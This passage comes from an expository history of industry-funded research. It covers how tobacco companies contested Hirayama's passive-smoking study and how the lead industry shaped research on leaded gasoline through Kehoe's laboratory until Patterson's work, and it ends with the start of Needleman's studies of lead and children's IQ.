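Chance would produce a trend this strong in about one in a thousand studies. The raw counts give a ratio of only about 1.5 between the heaviest smokers' wives and the non-smokers' wives, and the rest of the difference comes from Hirayama's adjustment for age and occupation. He also checked whether smokers' households were simply unhealthier. Husbands' drinking made little difference to their wives' risk of lung cancer, and husbands' smoking made none to their wives' risk of stomach cancer. The link between husbands' smoking and wives' lung cancer held in both farming and non-farming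 families.

In the results, women who smoked had about 3.8 times the lung cancer risk of those who did not, and having a husband who smoked raised the risk about 1.8 times. A smoker's wife inhales far less smoke than a smoker, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that something had inflated the second figure.

### Paid critics and the Japanese spousal study

According to Ong and Glantz, in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*, the Tobacco Institute commissioned a critique of Hirayama's study from the statistician Nathan Mantel and built an advertising campaign around it that reached an estimated 80% of Americans. The institute called Hirayama's conclusions invalid, but Mantel told *Time* only that his review raised questions about the study. The *British Medical Journal*, which had published the original paper, printed Mantel's criticism and Hirayama's reply. Hirayama's fuller figures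 later confirmed his analysis. An Australian court ruled that a similar advertisement there was false and misleading.

In a July 1981 memorandum, one Brown & Williamson lawyer told another that industry scientists had reviewed Hirayama's work and thought it correct, and that the Tobacco Institute knew this when it attacked him. The memorandum is only second-hand evidence of what the scientists thought. If it is accurate, the campaign was manufactured doubt, even though some of the objections to the study were sound.

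Ten years later the companies commissioned a study. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (Hong and Bero, 2002) reconstructs its history from 48 internal documents. The companies thought only a Japanese study by Japanese investigators could credibly counter Hirayama's. Philip Morris paid most of the cost, and the industry's law firm, Covington & Burling, managed the project for $30,000. Chris Proctor, an industry scientist, was to be the "behind-the-scenes" director and would not be named on any publication. The named investigators were Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, two professors in Tokyo. One Philip Morris executive considered routing the money through an industry research centre to "hide" where it came from, but the companies paid directly.

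The project tested whether Japanese women told the truth about whether they smoked. Interviewers questioned 400 wives in Osaka and Shizuoka and collected urine samples. An R.J. Reynolds laboratory tested the samples for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. A high level suggested that a woman smoked, even if she had denied it.

Yano disagreed with Proctor about what the results meant, and in 1993 Proctor asked the companies to let someone else publish them. The paper appeared in 1995 with Peter Lee, a British statistician and long-term industry consultant, named as the only author. It argued that many Japanese smokers called themselves non-smokers, so studies like Hirayama's had little scientific basis.

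The article did acknowledge money from "several companies of the tobacco industry", as a company spokesman pointed out to HealthDay. But it did not mention that an industry scientist had directed the study, or that the principal investigator rejected its conclusion. In *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited*, Yano says he learned of Lee's publication only when he read Hong and Bero's article seven years later. He also corrects their belief that he had proposed the study, explaining that Proctor had approached him.

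### Misclassified smokers and confounding

Lee's objection was sound in principle. Suppose second-hand smoke is harmless, but some wives who smoke say they don't. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so these women are more likely than real non-smokers to have husbands who smoke, and the damage from their own cigarettes will look like damage from their husbands'. Cornfield's formula for a hidden trait also gives the size of this error. If smoking multiplies a woman's risk of lung cancer by 10, and secret smokers make up 6% of the supposed non-smokers with smoking husbands and 2% of those with non-smoking husbands, the study will report a relative risk of (1 + 9 × 0.06)/(1 + 9 × 0.02), or about 1.31, for a harmless exposure. Scientists with no stake in tobacco sales took the problem seriously too. According to *Passive smoking*, a 1986 journal article, misclassified smokers could produce a spurious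 increase in risk, while random errors could hide a real one.

But secret smokers could hardly account for Hirayama's result. In his study smoking multiplied women's risk by only about 3.8, so at least 39% of the supposed non-smokers married to heavy smokers would have had to be smokers themselves to produce a relative risk of 2.08. In Lee's own study, the share among all self-described non-smokers was 28 in 318, or about 9%. The comparison is rough, because Lee's subjects were younger, lived in cities and answered a quarter of a century later, but 9% is far below 39%.

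Yano thought even the 9% was unreliable. Eight of the 78 women who said they smoked had low cotinine, and he blamed the urine test because he could see no reason for a Japanese woman to falsely claim to smoke. Lee replied in *Japanese spousal study* that a smoker may have low cotinine because she has not smoked recently, and that typical levels were almost 100 times higher in smokers than in non-smokers. Lee's argument seems stronger. He was also right that counting smokers as non-smokers can exaggerate the danger, whereas Yano had argued that random errors would only conceal it.

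Yano's stronger complaint is that Lee's article did not fully report the project's test for confounding, which compared the diets and lifestyles of smokers' wives with those of other women. Only three of 54 questions showed a significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce, and this result supported Hirayama. Lee says he cut the table after a journal rejected an earlier version, and that it showed a generally poorer lifestyle among smokers' wives in a sample too small to be conclusive. His explanation may be true, but the sponsor wanted Hirayama discredited, and the article reported in full only the half of the project that served that aim.

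Later researchers dealt with both objections by measuring the errors and correcting for them. Hackshaw, Law and Wald (1997), in *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke*, pooled 37 studies and found that women who had never smoked had a 24% higher risk of lung cancer if they lived with a smoker. Correcting for diet and for smokers who said they had never smoked lowered the estimate. But women with non-smoking husbands also breathe some smoke at work and elsewhere, which makes the difference between the groups look too small, and correcting for this raised the estimate again. The final figure was 26%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 7% to 47%. The researchers also cited tobacco-specific carcinogens found in the blood and urine of exposed non-smokers, which questionnaire errors cannot explain.

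In *Passive smoking and lung cancer*, Lee (1998) objected that this overstated the strength of the evidence. Such a small excess leaves more room for argument than the fourteenfold difference Doll and Hill found for smoking itself. Still, the estimates have held up. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* (Akiba and Kinjo, 2020) cites a pooled relative risk of 1.28 from nine Japanese studies, with an interval of 1.10 to 1.48. Hirayama was apparently right that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, but he probably overestimated the increase in risk.

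### The Center for Indoor Air Research and Project Whitecoat

In 1988 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose name the executive had considered using as cover. Like the Council for Tobacco Research, it awarded money in two ways. Scientists reviewed applications for most of its grants, worth $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993, and 70% of these projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives on the centre's board chose the remaining projects, worth $4 million, and almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke.

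The executives mostly paid for studies of how much smoke people breathed rather than whether it made them ill. Bero suggests that the companies wanted evidence for their claim that exposure was too low to matter. Data from two of these projects reached hearings on workplace air, and data from a third reached a Congressional hearing on smoking in aircraft. Measuring exposure is reasonable science, but it could not show how dangerous a given exposure was. Congressional investigators found altered and fabricated data in one study, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking.

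In 1970, Philip Morris bought a research institute in Germany, which it used to study more sensitive questions. A Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, coordinated the work and reported to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. Much of the smoke bystanders breathe comes from the burning end of the cigarette. The institute published a study linking lung cancer to green tea, but the executives did not publish some studies indicating that smoke from the burning end is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales.

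Philip Morris also recruited scientists who had no visible connection with tobacco, under a plan called Project Whitecoat. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* quotes the plan's aims, which were to "resist and roll back smoking restrictions" and "restore social acceptability of smoking". According to notes on a London meeting in February 1988 by Sharon Boyse, a British American Tobacco scientist, Philip Morris proposed that in each important country a coordinating scientist and American lawyers would assemble a team to review the literature or do research, in order to "keep the controversy alive".

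According to Boyse's notes, the recruiters first asked scientists whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They collected CVs and dropped anyone who was obviously against smoking. They sent the rest a packet of articles, including some that found second-hand smoke harmful, and asked for their honest opinion. Only those who wanted to continue met a Philip Morris scientist.

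These efforts may have slowed regulation somewhat. Bero thinks the volume of industry comments probably delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's report, which classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992. The industry persuaded a court to reject the assessment on procedural grounds in 1998, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in 2002. The attack on Hirayama also backfired. Ong and Glantz write that the controversy drew in other epidemiologists who wanted to know who was right. By 1986 there were 13 studies, enough for the Surgeon General to conclude that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer.

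### Why review articles disagreed

Officials and journalists seldom read dozens of studies, so they depend on reviews. By the 1990s reviews of passive smoking contradicted one another, and in 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tried to find out why by examining 106 reviews of its health effects. Two assessors scored the quality of each review and recorded whether it concluded that passive smoking was harmful. The assessors did not know the authors' names or affiliations, or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

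Of the 106 reviews Barnes and Bero examined, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry reached that conclusion in 29 of their 31 reviews (94%), compared with 10 of 75 (13%) for other authors. The odds of reaching it were therefore about 94 times as high for affiliated authors. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, the odds ratio was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). None of those other factors predicted the conclusion.

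As with the meat studies, the odds ratio makes the difference look larger than the percentages do, since 94% is only about seven times 13%. An odds ratio becomes very large when nearly all the reviews in one group reach the same conclusion, and it then depends on very few cases. If four affiliated reviews had found harm instead of two, the unadjusted odds ratio would have been about 44. The confidence interval is wide for this reason, but even its lower end is far too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

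The odds ratio also doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. Project Whitecoat's recruiters screened out scientists likely to disagree. An author who had already published a sceptical review was an obvious person to invite to an industry symposium, and Barnes and Bero would then have counted him as affiliated. Selection of this kind could produce a huge odds ratio even if every author wrote exactly what he believed. The ratio doesn't show that the 29 reviews were wrong either, because that depends on the evidence about smoke.

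Tobacco companies could still mislead readers by selecting sympathetic scientists and helping them to write more, which could create much of the apparent disagreement among experts. Someone who counted all 106 reviews would have thought that more than a third of experts saw no danger, but only about one in eight reviews by authors without known industry ties reached that conclusion. The companies sponsored six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993. None of the 11 volumes was peer reviewed, and 41% of their articles were reviews, compared with 10% of a sample of journal articles on the subject.

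### Enstrom and Kabat

If sponsors often choose people who already agree with them, a reader cannot dismiss a sponsored study as bought. *Environmental tobacco smoke and tobacco related mortality* (Enstrom and Kabat, 2003), published in the *British Medical Journal*, is a good test of what to do instead. The two American epidemiologists used data on 118,094 Californians whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled in 1959, and tracked deaths among them until 1998. They focused on 35,561 people who had never smoked and whose spouses were also in the study.

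Women married to smokers had a relative risk of 0.99 for lung cancer (95% interval 0.72 to 1.37) and 1.01 for coronary heart disease (0.94 to 1.08), compared with women married to never-smokers. Adjusting for seven possible confounders made no important difference. Enstrom and Kabat concluded that the results did not support a causal link, though they could not rule out a small effect.

The Center for Indoor Air Research had paid for the last part of the work. Enstrom and Kabat disclosed this in the paper and explained that a public programme funded by California's cigarette tax had supported the project earlier, then declined to continue. Enstrom said he took tobacco money because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere. In Quillette's *Dogmatism Data and Public Health* (2023), Kabat recalls that he had published data showing no clear association as early as 1985. He said he received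 no industry money until shortly before the 2003 paper. The Cancer Society had collected the original data decades before the centre existed. None of this resembles the hidden management of the Japanese spousal study, although McKee, in *Background must be examined*, called for an investigation into how the paper came about.

The critics' best argument was that the study measured exposure to smoke poorly. In 1959 Americans smoked almost everywhere, so a woman whose husband did not smoke still breathed smoke at work, on buses and in friends' houses. Suppose second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by 24%, and three-quarters of the women in the comparison group breathe as much of it as smokers' wives do. The comparison group's risk would then be raised by 18%, and the study would find a relative risk of 1.24/1.18, or about 1.05, instead of 1.24. Many husbands also gave up smoking or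 died during the study's 39 years, but their wives were still counted as exposed.

Enstrom and Kabat replied that in a later survey, women whose husbands had smoked reported more total exposure than the others. This shows that the two groups' exposure differed, but not that the difference was large enough for the study to detect a modest effect. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids pointed to a larger Cancer Society study that found more lung cancer and heart disease among those exposed. That study began in the 1980s, when people were exposed to less smoke outside the home.

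The lung cancer result conflicted less with earlier research than the uproar suggested. Its interval of 0.72 to 1.37 includes the 24% increase that Hackshaw and colleagues had found, so the paper was compatible with both no effect and the accepted one. The heart disease result did conflict with earlier research, because pooled studies put the increase at around 25% and the upper end of Enstrom and Kabat's interval was an 8% increase. The crude measure of exposure may explain the difference, but it would have been just as crude if the Cancer Society had paid for the whole study.

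## Leaded gasoline and forty years of research from one laboratory

When tobacco companies attacked Hirayama's study, epidemiologists elsewhere could check it against their own data, but hardly anyone could do the same for research on leaded gasoline. From the mid-1920s to the 1960s, most American research on lead in the human body came from one laboratory in Cincinnati, and the companies that sold the lead paid for the research.

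In December 1921, researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock, a rattle from badly timed combustion that limited how powerful an engine could be. The product went on sale on 1 February 1923 under the brand name Ethyl, which left out the word "lead". Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that Thomas Midgley, who led the research, hoped to capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make about $36 million a year. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and the chemical company DuPont was one of the manufacturers.

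Doctors had known for centuries that lead poisoned workers who handled it, and scientists objected before leaded gasoline went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A senior official there opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked DuPont about the risk, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident the average street would have too little lead to detect. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found these letters in government archives.

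General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline. The first agreement, in September 1923, barred the bureau from giving progress reports to the press. By June 1924 the company had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters in case a newspaper saw one. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had turned down an offer to study the additive for General Motors because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

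### Bayway and the 1925 conference

In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, developed tremors and hallucinations. Rosner and Markowitz count five deaths and 35 severe poisonings among the 49 men there. Men had already died at the Dayton and DuPont plants, where workers called one building the "House of the Butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects.

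The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway death, and said the danger of lead building up in the streets seemed remote. Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded gasoline. In May 1925, Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the companies, their critics and labour representatives together in Washington.

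Frank Howard of Ethyl told the conference that the additive was an "apparent gift of God", and he and his colleagues argued that nothing else would work, although they knew of alternatives. Kovarik quotes a 1922 paper in which Midgley listed alcohol and benzene among the substances known to reduce knock, and a letter from four months after the conference in which Howard praised Standard's own benzene blend.

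Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate the plants, promised that the company would stop selling leaded gasoline immediately if anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public. But he said nobody should discard so useful a material because of an opinion. His promise shaped the next forty years. Henderson and Hamilton instead wanted the companies to have to prove the product safe before selling it.

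Most of the public health officials present agreed more with Kehoe. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. This was an honest reading of thin evidence, although most of it came from the companies or the study they had paid for.

Some of the public reassurance was less honest. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department consulted for Ethyl while advising a labour group that opposed leaded gasoline, and he passed the group's criticisms to the government. He also wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* supporting the claim of "complete safety". Nine days before the conference, Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote in a confidential letter that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" and that unprejudiced people should measure it.

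The conference ended by asking for a committee of seven experts who would investigate using only public money and report by January if possible.

### What the committee found and who paid for the next study

The committee examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Leaded gasoline was used by 77 drivers and 57 garage workers, while 36 drivers and 21 garage workers did not use it. The other 61 men worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The doctors found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning in the men who used leaded gasoline. However, the drivers had used it for about two years, and lead accumulates slowly. The study also included no children.

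Public money paid for the committee's investigation, but its estimate of how much lead the public would breathe relied on a key figure from a test by Ethyl's own laboratory. When 70% of the lead did not turn up in the exhaust, the company's chemist concluded that it must have stayed in the engine. But an engine cannot store lead indefinitely, so the test almost certainly understated how much would reach the street.

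In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline if regulations controlled its distribution and use. It warned that conditions might become very different once leaded gasoline was widely used, and that even small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause poisoning or chronic disease. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. Many newspapers treated the report as a finding that leaded gasoline was safe, and sales resumed that June.

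Kehoe carried out the follow-up for Ethyl, without government funding, and found no evidence of a hazard. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, says the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice to continue the studies "at the expense of the industry most concerned". The quotation comes from a report Kehoe wrote in 1928, two years after the committee finished, so it is better evidence of how he justified the arrangement than of who proposed it. In the same sentence, Kehoe wrote that the service would supervise the work.

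### Kehoe's argument

The lead industry built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati for Kehoe. It financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director, told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe standards for lead. In 1966 he told the Senate that the makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for most of the research on lead in the general population. He was boasting, but his critics agree with this account.

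Unlike the Council for Tobacco Research, which had mostly avoided studying cigarettes, Kehoe studied the question his sponsors had been asked about, and he told the public that the science was settled in their favour. He began his argument by observing that everyone has some lead in their body. He found lead in soil, plants and food, and in people who did not work with it, and concluded that it was natural.

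Kehoe then argued that the body could cope with lead. Volunteers in his laboratory ate or breathed measured amounts of it for months or years, and he found that they generally came to excrete about as much as they took in. He also concluded that lead was harmless below a threshold. He said he had not found lead poisoning in anyone, even young children, with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The American average in the 1960s was about 25, so the public seemed to have a wide margin of safety.

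A balance between intake and excretion is weak evidence that lead exposure is harmless. Suppose someone absorbs *I* micrograms of lead a day and excretes a fixed fraction *k* of the total amount in the body, *B*. Lead builds up until *kB* = *I*, so the amount in the body settles at *B* = *I*/*k*. A person who absorbs thirty times as much will also reach a balance, but with thirty times as much lead in the body. Real bodies are more complicated, partly because bone stores lead for years, but Kehoe's volunteers could have reached a balance at a harmful level as easily as at a harmless one.

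Kehoe counted only illness that a doctor could diagnose as poisoning, so his threshold could not rule out milder damage, such as the effects on children's intelligence that researchers later reported at much lower levels. According to Kovarik, Kehoe's threshold of 80 micrograms nevertheless remained the criterion for diagnosing lead poisoning in adults until 1980.

Kehoe still held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted leaded gasoline. Alan Loeb, a historian quoted by Nriagu, points out that Ethyl could not lose under this rule. The company would be vindicated if its product was harmless, and otherwise could keep selling it for the decades that proof would take, while the public bore the risk. The rule especially favoured Ethyl because only Kehoe's laboratory had the money and experience to find that proof.

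### The contaminated comparison groups

To know whether people had too much lead, Kehoe needed to compare them with people who had not been exposed to industrial lead. He started with men at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead. They also had lead in their blood, which he took as a sign that it was normal. Critics pointed out that these men worked in a plant that made tetraethyl lead, so they could have been exposed too.

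In 1930 Kehoe went to a farming village on the Mexican plateau with no factories, mines or water pipes nearby. He collected samples of food, soil, blood, urine and faeces, and again found lead in everything. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, says the villagers cooked and served food in lead-glazed pottery, a dangerous source of lead. Kehoe had described the pottery himself when he published the survey. He later argued that long use had sealed the glaze and that the villagers probably took in more lead from soil on their food and hands.

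Even if he was right about the pottery, his comparison had another flaw. The chemicals, instruments and air in an ordinary laboratory contained lead, which got into the samples. A small amount added to every sample makes two groups look more alike than they are, and makes lead appear where there is almost none.

Kehoe later put the villagers' blood lead at roughly 20 micrograms per decilitre. He took this as the natural level, so the average American, at 25, seemed only slightly above it. But if the natural level was about 0.25, as later estimates suggested, both groups were contaminated, the villagers at 80 times that level and the Americans at 100.

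### Clair Patterson and the clean laboratory

Clair Patterson found the error while trying to date rocks. At the University of Chicago in the late 1940s, he and another student, George Tilton, were learning to date zircons, crystals about the size of a pinhead. A zircon contains uranium but almost no lead when it forms, and the uranium decays into lead at a known rate. Tilton measured the uranium and Patterson measured the lead, in amounts about a thousand times smaller than anyone had worked with before.

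They practised on a rock of known age, so they could calculate how much lead its zircons should contain. Patterson kept finding too much. In Caltech Archives' *Clair Cameron Patterson Oral History Interview* (1995), he recalled spending years tracing the excess to one source after another. A visitor's hair could contaminate the whole laboratory. He purified his water and chemicals, filtered the air, and made people wear gowns and masks. In 1953, after moving to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he used these methods to date the Earth at about 4.5 billion years.

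Patterson knew how much lead the zircons should contain, so when he measured too much, he knew something was wrong. Kehoe had no such reference value for human beings and could regard a similar excess as natural.

The lack of a rival laboratory was only one reason the error lasted. Patterson said tens of thousands of published lead measurements were wrong. A second medical laboratory using ordinary chemicals might well have repeated Kehoe's survey and got the same result. But someone with other funding would have had more reason to doubt it, and almost nobody in the field had other funding.

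Patterson next measured lead in seawater and found much more near the surface than in deep water. Ocean layers mix slowly, so the extra lead had probably arrived recently, and the lead burned in gasoline was more than enough to account for it. A group of oil companies was paying for this work because Harrison Brown, Patterson's former supervisor, had persuaded them that studying lead in sediments might help them find oil.

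Patterson and his colleagues also compared lead isotopes, which are atoms of lead with different masses. Their proportions vary with the source of the lead. Lead in snow from an isolated slope of Mount Lassen in northern California matched lead in the air of Los Angeles, about 500 miles away, and in gasoline from San Diego. The lead in the snow did not match prehistoric lead from the seabed off California, according to *Getting the lead out* (2015).

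In September 1965, Clair Patterson published "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man" in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. "Lead", an article in Caltech's magazine that October, gave his estimates of how much lead people absorbed each day.

| Source | Natural, micrograms a day | Typical American in 1965, micrograms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
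| Tobacco, for smokers | None | 10 |

A non-smoker in a city absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead. Patterson estimated that the average American's body contained about 100 times the natural amount.

Nobody had measured an uncontaminated person, so Patterson inferred the natural figures from the chemistry and abundance of other metals, such as calcium and barium, in people and their surroundings. In the simple model of intake and excretion above, the two ratios should be equal, so the gap between 30 and 100 suggests how rough his estimates were. Even if the ratios were several times too high, Kehoe would still have been badly wrong about what was natural.

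Patterson also said that the lead levels doctors called "normal" were only typical, and that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". The second claim went further than his measurements, which showed how much lead people had absorbed but not what it did to them.

Kehoe had reviewed the paper for the journal that April. He recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults, and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology. He made a better case in a letter to the journal that September. He accepted that modern people absorbed more lead than their ancestors, but said the important question was whether the amount exceeded what the body could handle. He had found no increase in the lead in Americans' blood and urine over thirty years, and no poisoning below his threshold. Kehoe was right that a large increase in exposure does not by itself prove harm. But much of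 his evidence against harm came from his own laboratory, and he assumed that only diagnosable illness mattered.

### The Senate hearings and Patterson's funding

In June 1966 both men testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, had already told the subcommittee that low levels of lead might harm children and pregnant women. Kehoe said scientists had studied no other health problem in air pollution so intensively or with "such definitive results". When Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning, Kehoe said few would be as certain as he was, because he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive".

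Kehoe also testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen even as traffic grew, and he attributed the drop to cleaner coal. Needleman says Kehoe's early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, which may have been enough to create the downward trend. Patterson testified a week later and cited data from a federal monitoring network that showed lead rising in the same city.

When Muskie asked whether Patterson's way of separating natural, typical and contaminated levels of lead was logical, Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He directed much of his criticism at the Public Health Service, which had worked with the lead industry on a survey of lead in air and blood in three cities. He thought a health agency should not join the companies in deciding whether their product was dangerous.

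Accounts of the consequences for Patterson are dramatic but rest on limited evidence. Needleman writes that men from Ethyl tried to buy Patterson out with research money, that he then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that some of Caltech's trustees tried to get him fired. Needleman's source is a 1992 letter from Patterson. In his interview with Caltech Archives, Patterson said the oil companies stopped paying him after he published his finding about gasoline and the oceans, and tried to get the Atomic Energy Commission to drop him too. Kovarik writes that members of a Caltech board of visitors pressured Patterson's dean, whereas Needleman writes that trustees went to the chairman of his department.

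Patterson would have known that his contracts had ended, and Caltech confirms that the Public Health Service and the Atomic Energy Commission had sponsored his lead research. It is harder to establish the funders' motives, or whether anyone tried to have him dismissed, without records from the funders or the trustees. He found other funding and went on to measure lead in polar ice.

The evidence that Patterson was excluded from an expert panel is better. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Academy of Sciences to assess lead in the air. The committee left out Patterson and three other experienced researchers who were concerned about lead, although one of them, Tsaihwa Chow, became a consultant. Kehoe and employees of DuPont and Ethyl were also consultants. A DuPont scientist who had long argued that tetraethyl lead was harmless wrote the sections on lead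 additives and on the epidemiology of adults.

Harriet Hardy, an expert on metal poisoning, complained that the committee was unbalanced. The Academy answered that it chose people for their competence, wherever they worked. Needleman, drawing on a 1975 book by the journalist Philip Boffey, reports that the Academy thought two of the other excluded scientists might be disruptive. It may have thought the same of Patterson, but the quoted explanation did not mention him. The committee found no conclusive evidence that lead in the air raised blood lead levels. Patterson served on a second Academy committee, which reported in 1980, and insisted on adding a dissenting chapter.

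### Taking the lead out

Leaded gasoline began to disappear partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers planned to use converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required large cuts in exhaust pollutants other than lead. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it had less reason to defend the additive. From the mid-1970s, new cars with converters needed unleaded fuel.

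The EPA also wanted to reduce the lead in fuel for older cars. In 1973 it ordered refineries to cut their average from about 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 grams by 1979. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the rules as "arbitrary and capricious". In March 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the full court reversed the panel. It held that the law was precautionary, so the agency could regulate a fuel additive without first proving that it had harmed people.

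This was close to what Henderson and Hamilton had asked for in 1925, although the agency still had to justify its rules and Ethyl did not have to prove its product safe. Under Kehoe's rule, uncertainty had always been a reason to keep selling, but after the ruling Ethyl could no longer stop regulation just by pointing to incomplete evidence. Kovarik says the lawyers in the case did not know that experts had debated the same question fifty years earlier.

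The United States cut the limit on lead in gasoline to 0.1 grams a gallon in 1986 and banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Over roughly the same period, the average blood lead of American children under six fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre, a drop of 78%. Gasoline probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because manufacturers were also removing lead from house paint and food cans. But blood lead also fell in many other countries as they phased out leaded gasoline, so an unrelated change in America is unlikely to explain most of it. The drop also undermines Kehoe's claim that the public's lead was mainly natural, since a natural background would not have fallen so far in twenty years.

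Poorer countries often took longer to stop selling leaded gasoline. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, ended sales in July 2021, 98 years after the first sales in the United States.

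## Low-level lead, children's intelligence and the accusations against Herbert Needleman

Robert Kehoe had counted only lead poisoning that a doctor could diagnose. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, an American paediatrician, looked for milder damage in children who seemed well, and the lead industry spent years disputing his findings.

Needleman first needed to know how much lead each child had taken in years earlier. A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, because lead leaves the blood within weeks. Children's blood lead usually peaks at two or three, when they often put things in their mouths, and then falls. If two seven-year-olds both have 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, but one had 45 at the age of two, a study that tested their blood at seven would put them in the same group and miss any harm the early lead had done. Dentine, the hard tissue under a tooth's enamel, stores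 lead for as long as the child has the tooth. Milk teeth start to fall out at about six, so researchers could collect a record of early exposure by asking for them.

### The study of milk teeth

Needleman's team collected teeth from first- and second-grade pupils in the Boston area, 2,146 of them according to Mosman's *Lead and Delinquency*. *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead* (Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues, 1979) then compared 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. It excluded children who had suffered a head injury, had already had lead poisoning, or spoke a language other than English at home.

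The high-lead children had an average IQ of about 102, and the low-lead children about 107. The high-lead group also did worse on tests of attention and of understanding speech, and teachers rated them lower on nine of 11 aspects of classroom behaviour. The team found that none of 39 other variables, including the parents' IQ, explained the differences. Blood tests taken when some of the high-lead children were younger averaged 35.5 micrograms per decilitre, less than half the level at which Kehoe said poisoning began.

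Nobody would notice a loss of four IQ points in a single child, but the same loss across a population would put many more children below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. If IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, about 23,000 children in every million score below 70. If every child lost four points, about 42,000 would.

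### Ernhart's criticisms and the EPA review

In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, Needleman (1992) recalls that the lead industry said little about his study for six months and then began asking for his original data. He refused because he had seen industry technicians distort good data, but he shared his data with other scientists. His reason was understandable, but the refusal meant that he decided who could check his work.

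Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University, became Needleman's most persistent critic. In 1974 she had reported that, among black preschool children on Long Island, those with more lead in their bodies had lower IQs. She tested the children again at school age, and in 1981 concluded that any effect was minimal. She also criticised Needleman's study in that paper. He replied that her data still showed a significant link between IQ and the children's lead at school age, which she had attributed to chance. By his account, the lead industry's research organisation began funding her soon afterwards, and she testified for the industry against lead controls. If so, she doubted the effect before the industry funded her, as some scientists doubted the harm of smoking before tobacco companies recruited them.

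Ernhart and other critics thought Needleman had not adequately controlled for confounding. Children with high lead levels often live in old, run-down housing, and their parents tend to have less money and schooling, factors that also affect IQ. The critics also objected that he had not adjusted for the children's ages. Needleman answered that the IQ test already compares each child with others of the same age. Ernhart said this was not enough, although she had not adjusted for age in her own 1981 paper.

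They also suspected bias in how he had selected the children. A researcher who already knows the IQ scores can make lead appear to lower IQ by finding reasons to exclude bright children with high lead levels.

Finally, he had measured many outcomes. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). This is a good reason to distrust a single striking result among many. It is a weaker objection to the teachers' ratings, because the study found significant differences in nine of the 11, and chance alone would produce an average of about 0.55. However, a teacher who thinks a child is disorganised will probably also call him distractible, so the nine results are not independent evidence.

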